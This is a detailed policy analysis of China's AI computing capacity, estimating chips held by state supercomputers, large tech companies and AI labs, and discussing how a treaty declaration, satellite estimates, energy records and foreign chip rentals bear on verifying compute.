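The AI work that Dongarra describes is mainly scientific. Researchers have used LineShine to train multibillion-parameter models of the forces between atoms and to search ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. At an October trade fair, the centre also listed large-model deployment among the machine's uses (张, 2026, *WEC2026世界算力博览会盛启，共绘算力产业新图景*), but none of these uses amounts to pretraining a frontier language model.

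A treaty shouldn't exempt scientific supercomputers, because they can do large-scale AI training if someone adapts the software. *BaGuaLu* describes software that could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters on the new Sunway, an earlier Chinese supercomputer, at more than 1,000 petaflops in mixed precision. This result only shows speed, and a useful model would also need good data and weeks of reliable running.

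The TOP500 is not a complete register of AI clusters because owners choose whether to submit their machines. China had only 18 machines on the November list, but in June it had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

### What a declaration would gain by including them

Together, the machines add little to the national total:

| Machine | Status in late 2026 | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|
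| Cloud Brain II | Running in 2023 | 1,000 |
| Cloud Brain III | Part in trial operation | 10,000 |
| Zhengzhou core node | Running | 25,000 to 49,000 |
| LineShine | Running | 11,000 |
| Total | | 47,000 to 71,000 |

The group would add between 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points to a declaration's coverage, measured against the roughly 3.6 million H100e that Chinese companies could use. All 250,000 cards on the National Supercomputing Internet would add at most 3.4 points if the cards outside Zhengzhou were as fast as those in it, but many are probably older and slower.

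The size of these clusters matters more than their share of total compute. Three of the four have at least 10,000 H100e at a single site, and the Zhengzhou cluster may be larger than Alibaba's Zhangbei site. An exemption for "scientific" machines would therefore leave out some of the country's largest clusters. Companies can rent cards in Zhengzhou, and one official purpose of Cloud Brain III is to train Chinese large models. So a developer that reached its limit elsewhere could move a training run to an exempt machine.

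Including LineShine would also require a broader definition of an AI chip. A declaration that listed only GPUs and dedicated accelerators would omit the whole machine, although each LX2 does 16-bit arithmetic about 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. A threshold based on speed at low precision would include it. The drafters would have to set that threshold carefully, because other makers are also adding matrix units to server processors, and a low threshold could eventually cover ordinary office servers.

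China has already advertised most of these machines, so declaring them would reveal little. Inspecting them could be more sensitive, at least at Peng Cheng Laboratory. IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range* describes a facility there for practising cyberattacks and defence. It says the laboratory has ties to the military and that state hacking teams probably use the range. This is a secondary account, and it doesn't establish that military work runs on Cloud Brain. Even so, Beijing might well list the laboratory's chips but refuse to show foreign inspectors its job records.

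## Clusters owned by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei

One Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has more AI compute than the four state research machines combined. It is one of several sites where China's largest technology companies run their own models or rent chips to customers. None of these companies tells investors how many AI chips it has, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from the companies' spending or from satellite photographs of their buildings.

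### What the companies spend

Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). The increase looks large partly because Tencent spent only 13 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025, when a chip shortage was limiting its growth in mainland China, as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported.

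Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60 per cent from a year earlier, and 67.8 billion yuan in the previous quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Together, this is almost as much as the 120 billion yuan that Alibaba put into AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025. ByteDance and Huawei are unlisted and don't publish comparable figures.

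Tencent expects to keep spending near this level through 2027, and Alibaba expects its heaviest spending to last until mid-2028. But Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in November that the company might lower its long-term compute target because governments were changing their policies on computing power.

More of the money will probably go to Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that limits on advanced chips could delay its next model, but that Chinese suppliers could fully support inference. Alibaba is relying on its chip company, T-Head, whose next chip, the V900, is due on the market in early 2027. Huawei has shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply, so they will mostly stay in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

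### From yuan to chips

To convert spending into chips, an analyst needs a price per H100e, and the available prices differ a lot. Epoch AI assumes that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, $26 billion of it for servers and networks and the rest for land, buildings and power equipment. For Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, that works out at about $79,000 per H100e. Guizhou's reported spending in 2025 implied only $31,000. Tencent and Alibaba together spent $19.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would buy:

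$19.7 billion ÷ $79,000 ≈ 249,000 H100e

$19.7 billion ÷ $31,000 ≈ 635,000 H100e

The second result can't be right if the official totals are roughly correct, because all of China added only about 410,000 H100e that quarter. Even the first result would be 60 per cent of that increase and more than Huawei's average quarterly output for all its customers in 2026.

Much of the money must therefore have gone elsewhere, or paid for chips that hadn't arrived. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that prepayments had been abnormally high in the second and third quarters. Tencent's capital spending also covers land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Alibaba attributes part of its increase to more expensive components, the timing of purchases and extra CPUs, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). CPUs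 are general-purpose processors that AI agents need to run ordinary software, and they add almost nothing to a count of H100e. Both companies also have data centres abroad.

Lau also expects the same equipment to cost much less in 2028, so a forecast that converts planned spending at today's prices would understate how many chips that money will buy. Neither price fits Huawei well, because Huawei pays what its chips cost to make, and the same is partly true of Alibaba.

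A single quarter's spending is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips a company has. Figures for several years would be better, because prepaid orders are eventually delivered, but an analyst would still have to guess how much went to AI chips inside China.

### Estimating chips from rooftop cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and a large AI data centre needs rows of cooling machines on its roof or beside it to get rid of that heat. Epoch AI counts these machines in satellite photographs and measures their fans. It then estimates how much heat each can remove, using a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

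IT power = cooling capacity per machine × number of machines ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

H100e = number of chips × speed of each chip relative to an H100

"IT power" means the most electricity that the computers can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

The first step is fairly reliable. Going by the specifications alone, the real cooling capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. At a Google site in Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in the permit. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of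 1.4 of the true figure. Most sites in its database are American, though, and outsiders have fewer public permits for checking the estimates of Chinese sites.

The second step requires knowing which chip is installed, which photographs don't show. Epoch AI usually infers it from who was buying which chips a few months before the building opened.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Inner Mongolia hub, has three zones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes one because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

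A finished building may still be empty, so the evidence of use comes from signs of activity in satellite images. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans appeared in several positions in different colours because they were turning and the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running.

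The directory entry that Epoch AI keeps for the site gives lower power figures than the cooling estimate. It assumes that servers fill only about 76 per cent of the space, the reported rate of rack use in the Horinger development zone, and 0.76 × 286 ≈ 217 megawatts for all four buildings. The entry has the campus growing like this:

| Date | Building that starts work | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
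| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 | Building 2 (expected) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Building 6 (expected) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The August figure corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, enough to fill 273 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The last building adds a lot of power but little compute, because Epoch AI expects it to contain Ascend 950DTs, which do less arithmetic than the 910C.

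The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1,475,000 H100e, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Horinger's share of that depends on the date:

81,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 5.5 per cent in August

104,000 ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 7.1 per cent in late December

Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7 per cent, or one-fourteenth, of Colossus 2 in the same passage as the 81,000 figure. On current numbers, that share fits only if the fourth building is included. It would also fit the August figure if Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was about 1.13 million in November and has risen since.

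In August, Horinger had 14 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but a smaller share of its compute, because Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts and 1.9 million chips, more than twice as many as it had sold by March 2026.

### VNET's Ulanqab campus

The data centre company VNET runs an even larger site at Ulanqab, in the same hub. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that four buildings, which opened between July and December 2025, have 221 megawatts of capacity and 123,000 H100e. It projects 388,000 H100e by late 2027. VNET provides the buildings, and another company probably owns the chips. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user but labels both attributions speculative.

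The chip is a guess too. Epoch AI assumes Ascend 910Cs, and the result would be very different with another chip. Its estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, where it assumes Nvidia H20s, and for Colossus 2 show how much compute 221 megawatts could support:

| Hardware at Ulanqab | H100e per megawatt | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20s, as at Zhangbei | 190 | 42,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs, as Epoch AI assumes | 557 | 123,000 |
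| Nvidia's newer chips, at Colossus 2's efficiency | 1,184 | 262,000 |

The same photographs are consistent with all three results, the highest of which is six times the lowest. The third is unlikely because it would require about 105,000 smuggled chips at one site. H20s are a serious possibility, though the site would need about 279,000 of them, or about a fifth of all the H20s that China imported. The alternative is about 160,000 910Cs, or 18 per cent of all that Huawei had sold by March 2026, in buildings that were already running by December 2025.

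With H20s, the campus would also have about twice the memory speed it would have with 910Cs, and would be better suited to serving models than to pretraining. Anyone using satellites to verify an agreement could therefore misjudge the site's size and purpose.

The conversion from megawatts to H100e varies a little even for the same chip. Epoch AI estimates about 480 H100e per megawatt for the 910Cs at Horinger. At that rate, Ulanqab would have 106,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

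### A rough total for the four companies

Any estimate of what the four companies hold inside China involves guesswork, because there is no good public split of the country's chips by owner. One way to build it is to add up:

- **Legal imports, 322,000 H100e.** This is 70 per cent of the 460,000 in ChinaTalk's count. The 70 per cent is a guess, based on how much more these companies can spend than other Chinese buyers.
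- **T-Head chips, 70,500 H100e.** Most are probably in Alibaba's own data centres.
- **Two Huawei campuses, 162,000 H100e.** Cottier and Bye think that Huawei's site at Wuhu, in the east, matches or slightly exceeds Horinger, so this counts Horinger's 81,000 twice.
- **Ulanqab, 123,000 H100e.** This assumes that ByteDance owns the chips and that they are 910Cs.

The sum is about 0.68 million H100e, or 26 per cent of the official total for September 2026. Zhangbei's H20s are already among the legal imports. If Ulanqab also has H20s, or if its chips belong to someone else, the sum falls to about 0.55 million.

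The sum could also be much too low, because it includes few of the Chinese chips that Tencent and ByteDance have bought. China added about 0.72 million H100e between March and September 2026. If the four companies took half of that, they would have close to 1 million, without double-counting the growth at Horinger. A reasonable range is 0.55 to 1 million H100e, or a fifth to two-fifths of the official total.

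Other large companies have their own clusters. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If those chips are as fast as the 910C, they equal about 38,000 H100e.

The range covers chips that these companies own, but they don't use all of them themselves. Tencent is giving more of its compute to model services and chip rental, according to its results announcement for the third quarter of 2026. Part of Alibaba's cloud growth comes from AI labs that train and run their models on its machines. If chips were counted by user instead of owner, the rented ones would be counted under the tenants.

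### Private clusters inside the hubs

The four best documented sites belong to private companies, and all four are in hub regions:

| Site | Likely chip owner | Hub region | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | ByteDance (speculative) | Inner Mongolia | 123,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Inner Mongolia | 81,000 |
| Wuhu | Huawei | Yangtze River Delta | 81,000 or more |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 32,000 |

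The 317,000 H100e in the table count as part of the network only if it is defined by location rather than by state ownership. Private compute is therefore not the same as compute outside the hubs, and confusing the two produces impossible totals. Officials place more than 85 per cent of China's AI compute, about 2.2 million H100e, in the hubs and the three electricity zones. Treating all of that as state compute and adding 0.68 million for the four companies would give 2.9 million, which is more than the official total for the whole country.

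Cottier and Bye searched mainly in the major hubs, so they were more likely to find sites there. The table therefore doesn't show that private companies build all their large sites in the hubs. Companies also have reasons to build outside them, as ByteDance's supplier Chindata did near Datong.

### What the state can already learn

Chinese officials can find these buildings without satellites because local governments allocate the land and approve construction. VNET announced the Ulanqab project at a signing ceremony with the city government, and Epoch AI derived its December date for Horinger's fourth building from a local government notice about the building's completion filing in September. Someone must also be counting the racks in use at Horinger to produce the 76 per cent figure.

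Energy reviews give officials a number for each site's size. The NDRC's rules require a review before construction of any project that would use at least five million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Running at 70 per cent of capacity, the computers at Horinger would use:

170,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 1.04 billion kilowatt-hours a year

That is about 200 times the threshold, so a company could hardly build such a site without the planners knowing. Once the site opens, the grid company's meters record how much electricity it uses. Officials could skip the rooftop step of Epoch AI's method and start from measured power. They would still need to know which chip the site uses, because the range of 42,000 to 262,000 H100e at Ulanqab would remain even if the power figure were exact.

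Officials have also asked companies about their chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had summoned Tencent, ByteDance and others to explain why they were buying Nvidia's H20s when Chinese chips were available. The following month, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The state can learn from such conversations how many chips a company wants, which models and for what purpose, but not necessarily where the chips went after delivery. Companies are also unlikely to volunteer information about smuggled chips.

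Together, these records could support a fairly good site-by-site estimate, even for clusters that send nothing to the national platform. But they are scattered among local governments, grid companies, the NDRC and other regulators, so someone would have to combine them. None of the records is likely to include the serial numbers that a chip-by-chip declaration requires.

Huawei's own sites would be harder to check than Zhangbei or Ulanqab. At Horinger and Wuhu, Huawei both makes and owns the chips, so it could back up a false list with false sales records. An independent check would have to come from further up the supply chain, such as the factories that make Huawei's processors and memory.

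## The compute behind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other labs

Smaller AI labs rent some of the chips in the big companies' clusters. These labs often publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but disclose much less about their hardware. For more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed, Hugging Face found no public indication of which chips were used in training. More evidence is available about DeepSeek than about any of the other labs, and it ranges in quality from a detailed technical report to claims by unnamed officials.

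### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng that bought AI chips early. High-Flyer's second machine, Firefly II, cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). That is about 3,100 H100e.

The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model came from a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s:

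2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The figure left out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia's records support the account of the hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that US congressman John Moolenaar cited the records in a letter about how Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get the most out of H800s for its next model, R1.

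The public statements since then mostly concern serving. Huawei (2025) said its cloud had supported DeepSeek's fast-growing traffic in early 2025, while its engineers improved how Ascend 910B and 910C chips ran models. According to index.vn (2026), DeepSeek said when it previewed V4 in April 2026 that the larger version, V4-Pro, could become much cheaper once Huawei delivered Ascend 950s in volume. V4 was running on Ascend 950s by June, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Reuters reported that Ascend chips had also been used for some of the training. Tech Buzz China points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei didn't specify which used its chips.

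DeepSeek's models also run on other companies' chips, because anyone can download the weights. Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds both offered V4 on the day it came out, and Tencent served it from Singapore as well as from China. A count of chips by user would list these under Alibaba and Tencent.

### The leaked minutes

In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors spread online. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reported from a copy that DeepSeek had computing resources equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg hadn't verified them. But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests at least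 some of the remarks are genuine.

Liang also told the investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than larger internet companies got, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. At half an H100 each, the rate that Epoch AI uses, these chips are about 8,000 H100e. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes them. The leaked total is therefore somewhere between 20,000 and 28,000 H100e, or about 1 per cent of China's official total for September 2026. (This assumes that "H-series" meant H100s or H800s. If Liang was counting in H20s, 20,000 of them would be only 3,000 H100e.)

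If most of the hardware arrived in early summer, DeepSeek probably had fewer than 10,000 H100e of its own when it previewed V4 in April. It must have trained V4 on a fairly modest cluster or rented more chips.

Tech Buzz China checked whether the Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's users. It estimated that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if they ran only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek's revenue and prices imply demand of roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly handle most of the paid traffic and much of the reinforcement learning, leaving Nvidia chips free for pretraining. This fits another remark in the minutes, where Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek's larger competitors need Huawei's chips more than it does because DeepSeek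 can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### The Blackwell allegations

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. Each Blackwell chip is about 2.5 H100e, and the United States has not allowed their sale to China. The news site The Information, citing six unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had several thousand of them and that smugglers had used fake data centres as fronts. Even 3,000 of these chips would be about 7,500 H100e. Nvidia called reports of such smuggling far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

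In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government got this information, according to Arab News. The official expected DeepSeek to remove signs of the American chips and credit Huawei's instead, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

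In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence. Before training begins, a developer fills the model with random numbers. The chip generates them in parallel threads, and their pattern depends on the number of threads, which differs between Hopper and Blackwell. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. The researchers searched for the settings that best reproduced those traces in published weights. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. For DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the researchers confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips.

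Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, points out that the finding rests on that one inferred number of threads, and that the researchers ruled out an AMD chip for only one model. A lab could also create the starting numbers on a Blackwell and then train on another type of chip, though it would have little reason to.

The weights also don't show where the chips were. The US official said DeepSeek's were in Inner Mongolia, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that Chinese labs still do most frontier training on Blackwell-class hardware belonging to partners abroad. A Chinese declaration organised by site could in principle include a cluster in Inner Mongolia, although the owner would have to admit to breaking US export controls. It would leave out chips in another country.

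### State money and the Ulanqab campus

Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partially state-owned. The state's share is probably small. In its first outside funding round, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 367.5 billion before the new money, according to Zhang. Liang put in 20 billion of that himself, so all the other investors together bought:

(50 − 20) ÷ (367.5 + 50) ≈ 7 per cent

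A national AI investment fund invested in DeepSeek alongside Tencent and several other companies, so the fund must have bought less than 7 per cent. A stake like that can come with special rights, but it wouldn't make DeepSeek's chips state property under an ownership test.

DeepSeek's largest project is in Ulanqab, in the Inner Mongolia hub. The company has confirmed little about it, although one of its job advertisements mentions building a gigawatt-scale data centre campus. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that DeepSeek planned to add about one gigawatt of capacity there, partly in its own buildings and partly in leased ones, and wanted some of it running by late 2027 or early 2028 (ifeng, *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力*, 2026). In September, TechNode (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was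 building in Inner Mongolia, to serve users rather than to train models.

Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Huawei's whole Horinger campus had in August. They would also make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascends draw about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 160,000 would draw about 230 megawatts, less than a quarter of the planned gigawatt.

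DeepSeek was probably operating in Ulanqab before it began advertising for data centre managers there in April. The city's big data bureau lists it with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies with model-training projects in the area. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek had most likely been using other companies' data halls and chips. If so, a list of Ulanqab's data centres by owner might not have included it.

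### Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2 on H800s, according to its 2025 technical report. Its successor, Kimi K3, which matches Blackwell, came out on 17 July 2026. ifeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions two days later because it was short of compute. There is little public evidence about who supplies its chips. Alibaba is a likely provider, since it owns shares in Moonshot and runs a large cloud business.

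In 2025, MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about $535,000. That is tiny compared with a frontier pretraining run, and a provider could host it in a small part of one data hall. MiniMax's newer models also match Blackwell.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has come closest to having its own site. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026), citing a person who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that in July Zhipu finished building a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. Ten days later, another Bloomberg report described the project as still under construction. Both reports could be right if Zhipu had finished the buildings but not filled them.

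The site can't have been close to full. Epoch AI estimates that two Inner Mongolian campuses using Huawei's 910C hold 480 to 557 H100e per megawatt. At that density, one gigawatt would hold about half a million H100e, a fifth of the official national total. Bloomberg's source said Zhipu had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 910Cs would total 38,500 H100e and fill less than a tenth of the site.

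### Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips

Meituan's claim to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese chips is the strongest any company has made about Chinese hardware. The company says it used no foreign chips and serves the model from the same cluster. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* notes that Meituan hasn't named the chips' maker. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which cuts the compute needed for training by about 97 per cent compared with using them all.

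Tech Buzz China tested the claim by estimating how long the run would take. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Meituan trained on 35 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

To get from operations to days, the analysts needed to know the chip. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C, with 128, and points to the older 910B or something similar. Huawei has reported using about 30 per cent of its chips' peak speed in a well-tuned training run. If the cluster also loses 40 per cent of its time to failures and delays, a figure within the analysts' range, then:

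1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.76 × 10¹⁴ per second × 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 1.7 million chip-days

That is about 34 days on 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China calculates 33 days and finds its estimate of chip-days consistent with Meituan's own report. The claim is plausible, but Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat-2.0 also performs well below the best models. The cluster would be about 19,000 H100e if it used 910Bs, half as much as with 910Cs.

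### How much compute a frontier run needs

Kimi K3 is a better test than LongCat-2.0 because it competes with leading American models. It uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used to train the model, so Tech Buzz China assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same figure it uses for LongCat. It estimates that training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the simple formula gives.

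DeepSeek's V3 provides a real exchange rate between operations and chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H800 has the same peak arithmetic as an H100. If Moonshot's engineers were as efficient as DeepSeek's:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 7.3 times the work of V3

7.3 × 2.788 million hours ≈ 20.3 million H100e-hours, or about 845,000 H100e-days

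845,000 ÷ 20,000 H100e ≈ 42 days

A cluster of 20,000 H100e could therefore pretrain a model like K3 in six weeks. It could consist of just 8,000 of the newer Blackwells. The same method gives times for a smaller and a larger run:

| Training run | H100e-days | On 20,000 H100e | On 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116,000 | 6 days | 1 day |
| Kimi K3 (estimated) | 845,000 | 42 days | 8 days |
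| Model with 800 billion active parameters, 35 trillion tokens | 5.9 million | 10 months | 59 days |

In the leaked minutes, Liang puts today's largest models at about 800 billion active parameters and says DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on compute. The times for 100,000 H100e are optimistic, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and failures. The K3 run would also take more compute on Huawei hardware. Tech Buzz China estimates 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 1.2 million H100e-days.

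The final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, once experiments and later training are included. If it is one-fifth, developing K3 would take about 4.2 million H100e-days. A lab with 20,000 H100e could do that in seven months.

Yet 20,000 H100e is only 0.8 per cent of China's official total for September 2026. A declaration that covered 99 per cent of that total could leave out 26,000 H100e, enough to pretrain a model like K3 in about a month. High coverage would therefore be good evidence of China's ability to serve AI to its population, but much weaker evidence of whether a lab was training a new frontier model on undeclared compute.

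### What a list of sites would miss

A declaration organised by site would give each site's address, owner and chips, but not necessarily its tenant. DeepSeek's compute could be listed under a landlord's name in Ulanqab and a cloud company's name in another city, and any chips it rented abroad would be missing. An agreement that limited each developer's compute would need DeepSeek's total, which nobody could calculate from such a list.

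A lab that split its work between providers, with 4,000 H100e at each of five sites, couldn't easily use all 20,000 for one pretraining run. But it could use them to run experiments, generate attempts for reinforcement learning and serve users. These uses may account for most of the compute in a model's development, and each site would look ordinary on its own.

Rentals also change faster than buildings. If China updated its list once a year, a lab could rent 20,000 H100e the week after an update, finish a K3-sized run in six weeks and return the chips. The next list would show the same chips in the same hall, so the rental would appear in neither list even though both were accurate.

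Catching this would require providers to report the dates of each large rental and name the customer, as centres on Xiamen's platform already do. Labs could separately declare their own contracts, including those abroad, and inspectors could compare the two lists. A lab that rented through subsidiaries or middlemen would appear under several names, so the agreement would also have to make each customer name the company that controls it.

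## Compute rented outside China

When a Chinese developer rents chips abroad, one company often owns the building, another runs the chips, and the developer sends its jobs over the internet. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, so Alibaba could use the chips without importing them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report on the arrangement.

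Renting abroad gives Chinese companies access to chips that they can't legally buy and that provide more compute per dollar. Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent for a large Nvidia campus in Johor and $79,000 for Huawei's campus at Horinger. Epoch AI assumes the same cost per gigawatt at both, so the whole difference comes from how much compute the chips provide per watt.

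### Deals with known chip counts

Few of the deals have a published number of chips. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026, is for about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell chip. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two others. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At 2.5 H100e per chip, and with DeepSeek's efficiency in training V3, the three could do this:

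| User | Provider or site | Chips | H100e | Time to pretrain a model like Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | 9 days |
| Tencent | Japanese provider | 15,000 | 37,500 | 23 days |
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 | 5 months |

The training times assume that all the chips in a deal are in one cluster, which the reports don't establish. Noah Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That is fair for the very largest models, which would take almost three years to train on these chips, but the same chips could in principle repeat V3's final training run in 20 days.

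Together, the three deals provide about 133,000 H100e. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor is probably larger than any of them, but estimates of its size vary. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted US technology through clouds in other countries, according to Noah Tan.

### What US law allowed

Until November 2026, US law generally permitted these rentals, even when the chips were in the United States. Export controls cover sending a controlled item abroad, but a cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

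There was a limited exception for military work. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS warned in 2025 guidance that access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Congress has been trying to change the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of a controlled item in the same way as its export. One version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed another by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported. That bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

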